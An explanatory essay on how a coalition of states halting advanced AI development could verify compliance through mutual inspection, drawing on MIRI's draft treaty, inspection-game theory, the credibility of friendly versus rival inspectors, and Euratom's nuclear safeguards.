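# Mutual inspection among allies as a way to police an AI halt coalition

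## What members of an AI halt coalition would need to check

Under mutual inspection, each state in a group inspects other members and is inspected by them. States have used versions of it to police limits on weapons and nuclear material. It is also one option for policing an artificial intelligence (AI) halt coalition, a group of states that have agreed to stop developing AI beyond a set limit. No such coalition exists as of December 2026, so any account of how its members would check on each other is inferred from draft agreements and from inspection schemes in other fields.

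A halt is hard to inspect because coalition members would want to know that banned AI work is not happening in buildings where the same machines still do lawful work. Under a disarmament treaty, by contrast, inspectors can count missiles and watch workers cut them up.

### Why proposals watch large-scale training

Developers train an AI model with software that repeatedly adjusts the billions of numbers inside it until its answers improve. Running the finished model, to answer a question or write a program, is a separate activity called inference. Both training and inference use compute, the computing power that comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres, which are buildings that house servers and their power and cooling systems. Engineers measure the size of a training run by counting arithmetic operations, or FLOP (floating-point operations). A training threshold limits how many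 of these operations may go into one model.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets out a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that argues for a halt. The treaty limits the computation used to train a model, as a stand-in for what the model can do. Limiting abilities directly would make more sense, and the researchers say they would prefer it, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

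Chips are easier to watch than software or ideas. Training a leading model takes thousands of them, and few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors inside them, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that the most advanced factories need. One Nvidia H100, the unit of measurement in the MIRI draft, draws 700 watts, roughly as much as an average American home. A site with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much electricity as a small city.

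Limits on chips become a weaker check on AI ability as algorithms improve, though. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, an exemption for groups of up to 16 chips would have to shrink to about five chips after one year, and to fewer than two after two years, to give the same assurance. This algorithmic progress is their main reason for wanting to restrict research as well as hardware.

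### What the MIRI draft would forbid

The draft dates from November 2025 and aims to prevent artificial superintelligence, AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out humanity's destruction. It says the halt might need to last decades. It also describes its numbers as guesses, and those numbers determine how much there is to inspect.

The draft would ban any new training run above 10²⁴ operations, and any further training of an existing model above 10²³. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would have to report the run in advance, show inspectors the code and data, use only techniques on an approved list and wait for written permission. Smaller runs would have no oversight. These limits are below the level that companies had already reached. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026)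 counts about 30 models that had passed 10²⁵ by 2025. Companies could still run most of the models they had already built.

To make the limits checkable, the draft would require each state to house any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a declared facility. States would have 120 days to submit a register of these clusters, with locations, quantities and serial numbers, and would have to update it every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and prior approval. Monitoring would begin at the factory, and any factory that nobody could monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

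Inspectors would continuously monitor what the chips at declared sites were doing. Suggested methods include cameras, power readings and rerunning declared work. If inspectors could not be sure enough of what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. The research rules would cover more efficient training methods, training spread over scattered small sites, approaches to AI beyond machine learning, and better AI chips. Work on particular applications such as medical diagnosis would remain legal.

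### Starting with rivals or starting with friends

The United States and China would be the only initial members of the governing council, each with a veto, and officials of both would have to approve every mid-sized training run on the spot. Scher and colleagues choose these two countries because they lead in AI, and because an American halt on its own might buy about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They expect each government to assume that the other is hiding chips, so both would keep up their own surveillance through national technical means, such as satellites, signals interception and other remote methods.

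MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that rivals would join a halt because a large enough shared threat overrides old hostility. It compares the plan to wartime alliances between enemies, such as the Western powers and the Soviet Union against Hitler, or the Chinese Nationalists and Communists against Japan. It also distinguishes the plan from nuclear nonproliferation, which keeps an existing technology from spreading. A halt would stop everyone, including superpowers, from building the prohibited AI at all.

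The wartime comparison helps explain how enemies might reach an agreement, but it is less useful for verification. Allies in a war can see whether a partner is fighting, whereas a partner in a halt contributes by not doing something, which is much harder to see from outside. MIRI itself acknowledges the possible objection that AI is not a clear or external threat in the way an invading army is.

*How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a binding agreement among middle powers, states that can neither win an AI race nor persuade the superpowers to abandon one. The agreement would take effect once its signatories had at least 20 per cent of both the world's economic output and its population. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and refuse AI services from them. If an outsider crossed agreed lines, members would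 jointly increase penalties, up to full economic isolation. These measures are meant to make staying out so damaging that a superpower eventually joins, which would leave its rival badly exposed.

A coalition of that size would have to extend beyond close allies. The European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia together have a little under a tenth of the world's people, so the population test would require India or several other very populous countries. Washington could also pressure members individually. However, some of the tightest bottlenecks in the chip supply chain, most obviously ASML's factories, are outside both superpowers. MIRI has separately argued that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could be effective without worldwide adoption.

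For verification, the middle-powers plan points to Articles IV to IX of the MIRI draft, under which American and Chinese officials approve training runs, interview researchers and sit as auditors inside risky organisations. A coalition that begins without either country needs others to do those jobs, and the plan leaves open who they would be. The natural candidates are the coalition's own members.

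### Four things to establish about another member

Each member would need to know where the other members' chips are, regardless of who does the inspecting. For large declared sites, this mostly means comparing the register with sales records and with what inspectors find in the racks. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to know about these large sites already.

A member would also need to know what the declared chips are doing. An inspector cannot tell by looking at them, since the same chips can train a new model or run an old one. Technical checks can tell the two apart, for example because training needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does. The MIRI draft concentrates on training because it judged, in August 2025, that existing models could not obviously do much to speed up AI research just by running. That judgement looks dated, since by July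 2026 employees of the leading companies were publicly worried about automated AI development. If running a model can itself advance the technology, inspectors would also have to find out what the model is working on, which is far more intrusive than checking whether chips are being used for training.

Members would also need to look for undeclared sites. How hard a site is to find and how long it would need to break the rules both depend on its size. Scher and colleagues estimated the figures below, assuming that the chips run at half their maximum speed.

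| Size of site, in H100-equivalents | Time to reach the banned 10²⁴ operations | How hard it is to find |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 3 hours | hard to hide |
| 10,000 | a little over a day | probably within reach of intelligence services |
| 1,000 | 12 days | unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | quite difficult below this size |
| 16 | 2 years | challenging |

Mid-sized hidden sites are the main worry. A site with a few hundred chips might escape satellites and still finish a forbidden run within weeks or a few months. To catch such sites, the draft allows challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites, capped at 20 a year in any one country. The host would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. A hidden site with 10,000 chips could finish a run in little more than that, although other states could watch the site and search departing vehicles in the meantime.

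Finally, members would need to check whether anyone is doing banned research, which seems the hardest thing to verify. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work. These numbers are small enough for interviews and protected whistleblower channels to be useful. A large secret programme would probably leak, but Scher and colleagues admit that one run by a handful of researchers with ordinary computers and a new idea might not. A register of chips would not reveal such a small group either.

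### Who would inspect, and what a member would give up

In state-on-state inspection, the inspectors are officials of another member state and act for it. The American and Chinese officials who would approve training runs under the MIRI draft are an example. A common inspectorate is a standing body that the members set up together, and its inspectors act for that body rather than for their home states. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, another version of the text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would create one, with a 15-seat council.

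The two versions differ in who can block an inspection and who learns from it. In the US–China version, a challenge inspection needs the consent of the whole council, so either government could veto a visit to its own territory. In the agency version, a majority vote is enough. Under the US–China version, both governments would also receive everything the joint technical body learns. The agency would keep information about declared training runs to itself unless it found a violation.

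Members could also delegate the work to an existing body. The parties to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gave inspections to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which was founded in 1957, more than a decade before the treaty took effect. Delegation can also extend inspections to places outside a treaty. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet it admits IAEA inspectors under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States, and Scher and colleagues suggest something similar for Taiwan's chip factories. However, no international inspectorate exists for AI.

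Governments that object to inspection often say they will not cede sovereignty, which can mean different things. Sometimes they mean that they don't want foreign officials on the premises. The MIRI draft would have inspectors physically present when training starts, and suggests they should be able to reach any large cluster within 12 hours of landing at an international airport.

Members may also worry about what inspectors would see. Training code and data are among a company's most valuable secrets, and some data centres belong to armed forces or intelligence agencies. Arms control agreements handle this problem through managed access, rules that let inspectors check what they need while shielding unrelated secrets. The draft does something similar by barring inspectors from taking data away and allowing more automated checks, with fewer foreign visitors, at sensitive sites. It acknowledges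 that members may find it unfair if some sites get gentler treatment than others.

A government may also object to taking orders. Under the draft, the technical body could pause a training run or have chips switched off, and its director could tighten the training threshold for 30 days without the council's agreement. A state that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and then surrender or disable its large clusters. Managed access doesn't address this objection, because a government might let inspectors into a data centre and still refuse to let them shut it down.

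### Where politics stands in December 2026

No group of states has agreed to a halt, and the proposals with political backing stop well short of one. On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter in which they asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to slow AI development. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported it the next day, and the letter had 1,324 signatures by early August (Willison, 2026). The employees asked for preparation, not an immediate slowdown, as Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for American legislation providing for outside testing, evaluators inside AI companies and government power to block risky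 training. He would back a pause only as a verifiable global freeze that includes China, according to *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026), and that condition excludes a halt among allies alone. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use the country's 2027 presidency of the G20 to win support for a "Manchester Compact". It would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). The Greek news site Enikos, summarising a Politico report in *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), describes the plan as a coalition of the willing and expects American reservations and Chinese ambitions to make consensus difficult.

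If a halt began among allies, its members would start with advantages that Washington and Beijing lack. They already share some secrets, and they have less reason to see a request for access as espionage. But they are also less willing to accuse each other, and they have more to lose from a quarrel. It is unclear whether inspection among allies is easier to agree on than inspection among rivals, or merely weaker.

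## What theory says about inspection by a friend

Theorists have rarely asked how allies would inspect each other's AI work. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of ways to verify AI agreements, doesn't cover how the parties would check on one another or what would happen after someone detected a violation. Older work on inspection, arms control and biased advice covers parts of the question, but most of it is about adversaries. What follows about allies is therefore partly inference, and the worked examples use invented numbers.

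### How much checking it takes to deter a cheat

The mathematical study of inspection began in the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned work on arms control. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys the resulting field, which now includes auditing and environmental surveillance. In an inspection game, an inspector with limited resources checks on someone who might gain by breaking a rule, and who chooses where and when to cheat with the inspector's habits in mind.

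*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) begins with ticket checks on Munich's public transport. A passenger who cares only about money compares the fare with the fine multiplied by the chance of meeting an inspector. If the fine is 20 times the fare, the two are equal when inspectors check one passenger in 20, and buying a ticket is cheaper when they check more.

A similar rule applies to treaties. Suppose a state would gain an amount *d* by cheating unnoticed and lose an amount *b* if inspectors caught it, both measured against complying. It does better to comply when the chance of detection is above *d*/(*d* + *b*). Inspectors need a better than even chance of catching it if the possible gain and loss are equal, but only a better than one in ten chance if the loss is nine times the gain.

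Suppose a member of a halt coalition has 75 declared sites and is cheating at one of them. Inspectors visit 25 sites, chosen at random, and a visit to the right site has an 80 per cent chance of exposing the cheating. The chance of catching the member is then 0.8 × 25/75, or about 27 per cent. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) uses the same kind of calculation for inspecting satellites, treating them as balls drawn from an urn without replacement, and describes it as the basis of the IAEA's system too.

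By Avenhaus's rule, a 27 per cent chance of detection deters only a state that would lose at least 2.75 times as much as it stood to gain. Three independent rounds of visits would raise the chance to 61 per cent. Cheating at two sites would raise it to 46 per cent in a single round, so a state that cheats has a reason to keep all the banned work at one site.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) applies this reasoning to a pause in AI development between a leading country and a follower. In the paper's main example, staying in the pause is worth 2.5 to each country, an undetected breakout is worth 3.2, and the open race that follows a detected breakout is worth 1.0. Cheating therefore gains a country 0.7 if undetected and loses it 1.5 if detected, so deterrence needs a detection chance of 0.7/2.2, or about 32 per cent. The 25 visits would fall just short of that. Even at 32 per cent,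 a country that cheated anyway, through miscalculation or because it valued AI more than the model assumes, would escape detection 68 per cent of the time. A coalition that feared even one breakout would therefore want far more inspection than deterrence alone requires.

Deterring a secret programme would also take more monitoring as the pause went on. Gan assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a programme that starts later catches up faster. The follower needs 12 months to catch up if it starts immediately, but 5.74 months if it starts two years into the pause. Inspectors therefore have less and less time to find the programme, and after about 19 months the necessary monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to either country. Closely matched countries need more monitoring from the start. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute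 as the leader takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring to deter. That would matter for a coalition of middle powers, several of which might have similar amounts of compute.

The 27 per cent figure depends on generous assumptions. One is that every site is equally easy to inspect. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that a rational violator will pick the route where detection is least likely. If visits to one type of site detect cheating only 30 per cent of the time, the violator will cheat there, and the chance of detection falls to 10 per cent. If the member cheats at a 76th site that it never declared, these visits have no chance of finding it. The visits also have to be unpredictable. Munich's habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before the inspectors reached them. Officials of allied governments talk to each other constantly, and one of them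 could easily reveal the date of a visit by accident.

Friends may also be tempted not to inspect at all. Avenhaus shows how this can happen when inspections sometimes produce false alarms that hurt both sides. An inspector who believes a state is honest would rather skip the visit, and a state that expects no visit has a reason to cheat. The inspector can solve this by announcing a policy in advance and sticking to it. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) similarly finds that if an inspector with a fixed number of visits can commit to a random schedule, the other side behaves legally as long as visits remain. A halt coalition would therefore do better to write the number of random visits into its agreement than to leave it to members' judgement, because members would find it awkward to ask to inspect a state they trust.

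Treating all members equally causes trouble as well. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, recall a dispute over whether the IAEA could use a single technical standard of detection for states with different incentives. They think it could not, and quote the American statistician Carl Bennett, who said the agency's administrators were "looking for a technical solution of a political problem". By the same logic, a coalition should inspect most heavily the member with the most to gain from cheating, probably the one with the most chips and the best researchers. That may also be the member the others most need to avoid offending.

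### What the inspected state gives away

More visits would fix much of this if their only drawback were the expense, which is the only one Gan counts. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that exposure is the bigger drawback. An inspector who confirms that a military base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack the base. In their model, one state monitors another that might arm. The inspector needs to see enough to catch cheating, but the host needs to hide enough that the inspector wouldn't do better by using what it has learned in a war or an arms race than by keeping the deal. If the inspector needs more access than the host can safely give, they can't make a deal that includes inspections.

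If inspection reveals nothing the inspector could exploit, however, the two states can always make a deal, no matter how tempting it is to cheat. The host can allow more access until the inspector is likely enough to notice any cheating. This is the best theoretical reason to think allies would agree to inspection more easily, since states that don't expect to fight each other have less to fear from what an inspector learns, such as where guards are posted.

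Coe and Vaynman say the trade-off is worse when the banned activity is small, quick or hard to tell from civilian work, because inspectors then have to look more closely. It is also worse when other secrets are kept in the same place. Forbidden AI work is hard to tell from lawful work because the same chips do both. The risk to other secrets varies by site. Inspecting a commercial data centre in a country with a free press reveals much less about national defence than inspecting one run by an intelligence agency.

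Better procedures can help too. In the talks on the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, the Americans first asked for inspections anywhere at any time, then realised they could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. They later devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a Soviet factory was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) draws roughly this line between allies and adversaries. It discusses a joint AI project among the United States and its allies, and rules out inviting adversaries such as China because the risk of espionage and theft would be too high. Coe and Vaynman expect open societies to find arms control easier with each other than with closed ones, but they limit that prediction to open societies that are adversaries. Allies seldom have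 a reason to limit each other's weapons, but they would in an AI halt, because a dangerous system could do harm no matter who built it.

Allies can still fear exposure, as one of Coe and Vaynman's cases shows. Under the Treaty of Locarno, Britain had promised to help defend France against a German attack. When governments discussed general disarmament in the early 1930s, the British opposed inspections, partly because inspectors would see how few weapons and supplies Britain had. The First Lord of the Admiralty called this the "bareness of the cupboard". Ministers worried that France would stop believing in the British guarantee if it found out. A member of a halt coalition might likewise want to hide from its partners how badly it protects its AI models from theft, or how little computing power it controls.

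Commercial rivalry is probably a bigger worry for AI. A defence treaty doesn't stop two countries' companies from competing, and an inspector who sees a firm's training code could help a competitor at home. Scher and colleagues quote a clause that would oblige an inspectorate to take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets. Companies may doubt that inspectors would keep this promise if an ambitious industry ministry pressed them for information.

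Secrets that an ally learns through inspection may also reach others. Coe and Vaynman report that the CIA penetrated United Nations inspection teams in Iraq and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. A hostile intelligence service could similarly exploit inspectors from a trusted ally, and each additional coalition member adds people who might leak. If China stayed outside a halt, a leak to Beijing could hurt the members more than anything they might do to each other with the same information.

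Alliances can also end, and a former ally keeps what its inspectors learned. In July 1940, after France had signed an armistice with Germany, the British navy attacked the French fleet at Mers-el-Kébir to keep the ships out of German hands. Floor plans of data centres and details of their power supply could stay useful for years after an alliance broke down.

A common inspectorate might ease all of these fears by telling members only whether a state is complying. Coe and Vaynman agree that such a third party could in principle remove the trade-off, but both sides have to trust it to keep secrets and to report any cheating it finds. A state may suspect that an inspector who favours the other side will keep quiet about its cheating, and that doubt is even stronger if the inspector is openly the other side's friend.

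### Whether to believe the inspector

A biased source can be more informative than a neutral one. The political scientist Randall Calvert showed in 1985 that a rational leader who gets imperfect advice may benefit from choosing a biased adviser. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers 1998) applies the idea to foreign policy. If an adviser who nearly always supports a policy comes out against it, the leader learns something they would not have learned from a neutral adviser's objection.

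*Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd 2002) extends the argument to mediators. During the Falklands crisis of 1982, the US secretary of state, Alexander Haig, warned Argentina's rulers that Britain would fight for the islands. He was right, but they did not believe him. Haig sympathized with Britain, so he had a reason to give the warning whether or not it was true. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin persuaded the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milošević, to accept terms close to those he had already rejected from NATO. Kydd argues that because Russia was on Serbia's side, Milošević could believe a Russian warning that NATO was ready to invade.

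Unlike mediators, inspectors can produce evidence. But evidence about AI work will often be ambiguous, and other members will then have to judge a report partly by who wrote it. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much the inspector's identity can matter.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a member is cheating, and that any inspector would find 80 per cent of the cheating. A neutral inspector reports everything it finds, and wrongly accuses 5 per cent of honest members. A friend reports only half of what it finds, and wrongly accuses 1 per cent. A rival reports everything, but wrongly accuses 30 per cent. The table shows what would happen in 1,000 inspections if the member was cheating in 100 of them.

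| | Neutral inspector | Friend | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating members accused | 80 | 40 | 80 |
| Honest members accused | 45 | 9 | 270 |
| Chance that an accused member is cheating | 64% | 82% | 23% |
| Cheating members cleared | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| Honest members cleared | 855 | 891 | 630 |
| Chance that a cleared member is cheating | 2% | 6% | 3% |

An accusation from a friend is the strongest evidence in the table, because friends rarely make one without cause. An accusation from a rival is more than three times as likely to be false as true. But a friend's clearance is the weakest of the three, leaving a 6 per cent chance of cheating, compared with 3 per cent after a rival's and 2 per cent after a neutral inspector's. A halt coalition would depend on members believing one another's clean reports, so the weakness of a friend's clearance matters more day to day than the strength of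 a friend's rare accusations.

How informative a friend's accusation is depends almost entirely on the assumption that friends wrongly accuse only 1 per cent of honest members. If they wrongly accused 2.5 per cent, their accusations would be exactly as informative as a neutral inspector's. A friend's clearance is weak evidence because friends are assumed to suppress half of what they find. If they reported 90 per cent, the chance of cheating after a clearance would be 3 per cent, the same as after a rival's. Statistics on treaties and peer review give some evidence of how lenient allies really are.

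The reliability of an accusation also depends on how likely cheating was to begin with. Close allies might put the chance that one of them is cheating at 2 per cent instead of 10. Even a friend's accusation would then be right only 45 per cent of the time, and a neutral inspector's about 25 per cent, so members would need to check again before acting on either. The satellite study includes a similar check, a follow-up measurement that weeds out false alarms.

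*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) recommends international inspection bodies, to avoid both lax self-policing and overreach by foreign authorities. But Kydd's model suggests that neutrality might not make inspectors credible. In the model, a mediator who has no stake in a dispute and only wants to prevent war has a motive to tell each side that the other is determined to fight, whether or not that is true, so neither side can rely on what the mediator says. Similarly, an inspectorate that wanted above all to keep a coalition together would have a motive to clear every member, as a friend might, even if it favoured no member over another.

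### When a friend catches as much as a rival

The table gives all three inspectors the same chance of finding cheating, which is unfair to the friend. If allies fear exposure less, they can let each other see more, so a friendly inspector may find things that a host would hide from a rival. Whether this makes up for leniency is a matter of simple arithmetic. Cheating comes to light only if an inspector both finds it and reports it, so friendly inspection detects as well as rival inspection when

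(friend's chance of finding) × (friend's chance of reporting) = (rival's chance of finding) × (rival's chance of reporting).

Suppose a friend with generous access would find 95 per cent of cheating, and a rival confined to a few rooms would find 60 per cent and report all of it. The friend would have to report about 63 per cent of what it finds (0.60/0.95) to expose as much cheating as the rival. If it reported only half, it would expose 47.5 per cent of all cheating, less than the rival, despite having found much more. Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025), in *The Choice of Political Advisors*, study a related choice, between an adviser who shares the leader's politics but knows less and one who knows more but is more biased. In their model, too, the leader gives up the better-informed adviser if that adviser's bias is large enough.

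More inspections can't fully make up for a reluctance to report. If the inspecting country decides case by case whether to report what it finds, more inspections give it more chances to do so. But if its government has decided for political reasons to protect a particular ally, it will suppress every finding. If there is a 50 per cent chance that the government has made such a decision, the chance of detection can't exceed 50 per cent, however often the inspectors go.

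Leniency also weakens deterrence. In the example with 75 sites, an inspector who reported half of what it found would cut the chance of exposure from 27 to 13 per cent. To be deterred, a state would then have to lose at least 6.5 times as much if caught as it stood to gain by cheating, up from 2.75 times. In Gan's example, halving the share of findings that reach the other side has the same effect as doubling the cost of monitoring, and the two countries would then never agree to the pause. If easier access among friends also halved the cost of monitoring, the two effects would cancel out.

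The break-even rule leaves out what happens after a report. Members might doubt a rival who makes so many false accusations. If they acted on only two-thirds of its true reports but on all of the friend's, the friend would need to report only 42 per cent of what it found. But allies may be reluctant to punish each other, which would raise the chance of exposure needed to deter cheating. If a cheat stood to lose three times what it might gain, a 25 per cent chance of exposure would deter it. If its friends halved the penalty, the chance would have to be 40 per cent.

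False accusations also weaken deterrence, since a state that expects blame whatever it does has less reason to comply. This reduces the rival's deterrent effect more than the friend's, but the rival still deters more. If a false accusation does as much damage as a true one, the table's figures for a site that inspectors are certain to visit imply that the rival would deter any member whose possible gain was less than 2.5 times its possible loss. The friend would deter only members whose possible gain was less than about two-thirds of their possible loss.

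A coalition could also send both a friend and a rival. If they inspected the same member separately and made their mistakes independently, the chance that the member was cheating would be about 2 per cent after two clearances, about the same as after one clearance from a neutral inspector. After two accusations it would be 92 per cent, higher than after a single accusation from a friend, a rival or a neutral inspector. Real inspectors would look at much of the same evidence, so the gain would be smaller. They might also behave differently once they knew about each other. Migrow and colleagues find cases in which a leader does better to stop consulting the friendly adviser, because that keeps the better-informed adviser truthful.

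## Euratom: a common inspectorate that outsiders would not trust alone

Friendly states have inspected each other's nuclear industries since 1960 through the European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom. Belgium, France, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands founded it by treaty in 1957, and it now covers all 27 members of the European Union. Its common inspectorate works for the European Commission, the EU's executive. Euratom has stronger legal powers over its members than the IAEA does, yet the Soviet Union would not rely on it to show that West Germany wasn't making bombs.

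The founders accepted inspection because they wanted nuclear power, not out of friendship. The United States, then the world's largest supplier of nuclear material, would export it only if buyers kept it in civilian use and could trace it. Anne-Friederike Mildenstein, a Commission legal officer, gives this history in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 114* (2026). She adds a second motive, to keep Germany, itself a member, from developing nuclear weapons.

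### Inspectors with the power to enter

Most safeguards agreements bind governments, which gather reports from their companies and pass them on. Under Chapter VII of Euratom's treaty, companies report directly to the Commission and only have to notify their own governments of what they have reported. The *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) requires anyone who builds or runs a nuclear installation to declare its basic technical characteristics and keep records that account for its nuclear material. The Commission must also approve the methods plants use to chemically process spent fuel, which is how operators extract plutonium. It can order companies to put surplus fissile material into supervised stores, and a halt coalition could treat idle AI chips the same way.

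The Commission has to consult a country's government only before an inspector's first assignment there. The inspector then has access "at all times" to the places, data and people that deal with nuclear material, as far as safeguards require. The government can send officials along, but they may not slow the inspector down. If anyone resists, the Commission asks the president of the EU's Court of Justice for an order, and the president must decide within three days. In an emergency the Commission can issue the order itself and seek approval afterwards.

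The IAEA's early inspectors had nothing like this access. Under their 1961 rules, the agency had to give at least a week's notice of a routine visit, and the host government chose the inspectors' port of entry and routes. David Fischer, who ran the agency's external relations from 1957 to 1982, describes these rules in an essay in *Nuclear Safeguards* (Fischer 2007). A Euratom member also cannot veto a visit, whereas either government could under the US–China version of the MIRI draft.

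If a company breaks the rules, the Commission can, in order of severity, issue a warning, withdraw financial or technical help, put the company under outside management for up to four months, or take away some or all of its nuclear material. An appeal suspends the penalty unless the court orders otherwise. If a government is at fault, the Commission can set it a deadline to comply and then take it to court. However, the Commission has no police, so it relies on the host country's officials to enforce an order for entry. A government set on building a bomb could refuse, although the refusal would alert the other members.

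These powers partly address the worry that allies will go easy on each other. A French or Dutch inspector who finds a problem in a German plant has to report it to the Commission, and no foreign ministry decides whether the report goes ahead. Member governments still have some influence because they choose the commissioners. The home country's administration also helps vet each new inspector, according to the European Commission's *Vacancy notice AST Euratom inspector* (2026).

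### Matching the books to the stock

Euratom's daily work is closer to auditing than to detection. According to the UK Government's *Nuclear Safeguards Bill Fact Sheet* (2018), software checks each company's declarations for errors and gaps, and matches every declared shipment within the EU to a declared receipt. Inspectors then compare the declarations with the plant's records and measure the material. At large plants they also rely on cameras, tamper-proof seals and fixed instruments that keep working between visits.

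Inspectors look for "material unaccounted for", which is the difference between the amount recorded in a plant's books and the amount physically there. Suppose a plant starts the year with 1,000 kilograms of uranium, receives 400 and ships 380. The books should show 1,020. If inspectors measure 1,017, three kilograms are unaccounted for. That could mean theft, but if the measurements are accurate only to within half a per cent, an error of five kilograms would be unremarkable.

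AI chips are easier to account for than nuclear material because they come in whole units with serial numbers, but the computing they do is harder to track. If inspectors could not account for 1 per cent of a year's computing at a site with 10,000 H100s, the missing amount would equal more than three and a half days of the whole site's computing, enough for three banned runs.

In 2016, when Britain was still a member, more than 130 Euratom inspectors carried out 1,167 on-site inspections. They were responsible for around 700 installations and more than 1,500 small holders of nuclear material. Almost a tenth of the inspections were unannounced. Even if each of these had gone to a different installation, only about one in six would have had a surprise visit that year. By Avenhaus's rule, a one-in-six chance of detection deters only a cheat who would lose, if caught, at least five times what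 they stood to gain. Cameras and seals raise the chance of detection at large plants, which inspectors also visit most.

Two units carry out Euratom's inspections today. One covers enrichment, fuel fabrication and reprocessing plants, according to the European Commission's *Euratom Inspectors* (2026). The other has 40 staff and covers several hundred sites, including reactors, spent fuel stores and research centres. The IAEA has about 275 inspectors regularly in the field, for more than 1,300 facilities and other locations worldwide. Euratom and the IAEA have each had roughly one inspector for every five sites. At that ratio, a halt coalition with 75 declared sites would need about 15 inspectors, though the continuous monitoring in the MIRI draft would require more. Software can save some of the labour. The Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards* (2026) describes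 a tool that cuts the number of camera events inspectors must review by 98 per cent.

In July 2025, Regulation 2025/974 replaced the detailed reporting rules from 2005. According to the European Commission (2025), the main changes are mandatory electronic reporting for companies, lighter duties for small holders of nuclear material, a requirement that builders of complex plants plan for safeguards from the design stage, and new forms for underground waste stores and novel types of reactor. The inspectors' powers, which come from the treaty, stayed the same.

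According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2023)793* (2023), a 2022 evaluation found that the old rules were becoming less effective, mainly because technology had changed. Member states then negotiated for months, mainly over the level of inspections (Pacheco, 2024). The new rules came about three years after the evaluation. If algorithms keep cutting the operations needed for a given ability by two-thirds a year, a training threshold left unchanged for three years would let through models that would have needed 27 times as many operations at the start. A halt coalition would need to change its rules faster than Euratom can.

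### The exemption that France needed

Euratom doesn't forbid nuclear weapons. Article 77 requires the Commission to ensure that material is not "diverted from [its] intended uses as declared by the users", and a member can declare a military use. Fischer notes that, of the main safeguards bodies, only Euratom has a charter that does not ban diverting safeguarded material to bombs.

Article 84 also exempts from safeguards any material undergoing special processing for defence, and the processed material while it is in a military establishment. France tested its first bomb in February 1960, a few months before Euratom set up its corps of inspectors, and did not have to leave the community or hide anything from it. A different body, the Western European Union's arms agency, was responsible for checking the weapons themselves.

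Civil and military work have never been easy to separate in practice. Some French installations are partly involved in producing material for defence, and the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025) still has a separate chapter of special procedures for them.

An exemption like this would do far more damage to an AI halt. Nuclear material needs special processing before it can be used in a warhead, so inspectors can identify where civil work ends, but chips need no such conversion. If a coalition exempted military data centres, a member could move banned training into one without breaking any rule, and the members with the largest armed forces would have the most opportunity to do so. Some of them may still refuse to join without an exemption, as France surely would have in 1957. Managed access at military sites would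 be a better concession, because inspectors would still get in.

### Washington lets Euratom inspect itself

Euratom's first serious critics were American. In the 1950s, US agreements to supply nuclear fuel or reactors generally gave American inspectors full access to the buyer's records and to the places where the material was held. The United States had made cooperation agreements with 42 countries by the end of 1959. In the joint power programme with Euratom, announced in June 1958, the State Department gave up its right to inspect and let the Europeans do the checking, which opponents called self-inspection.

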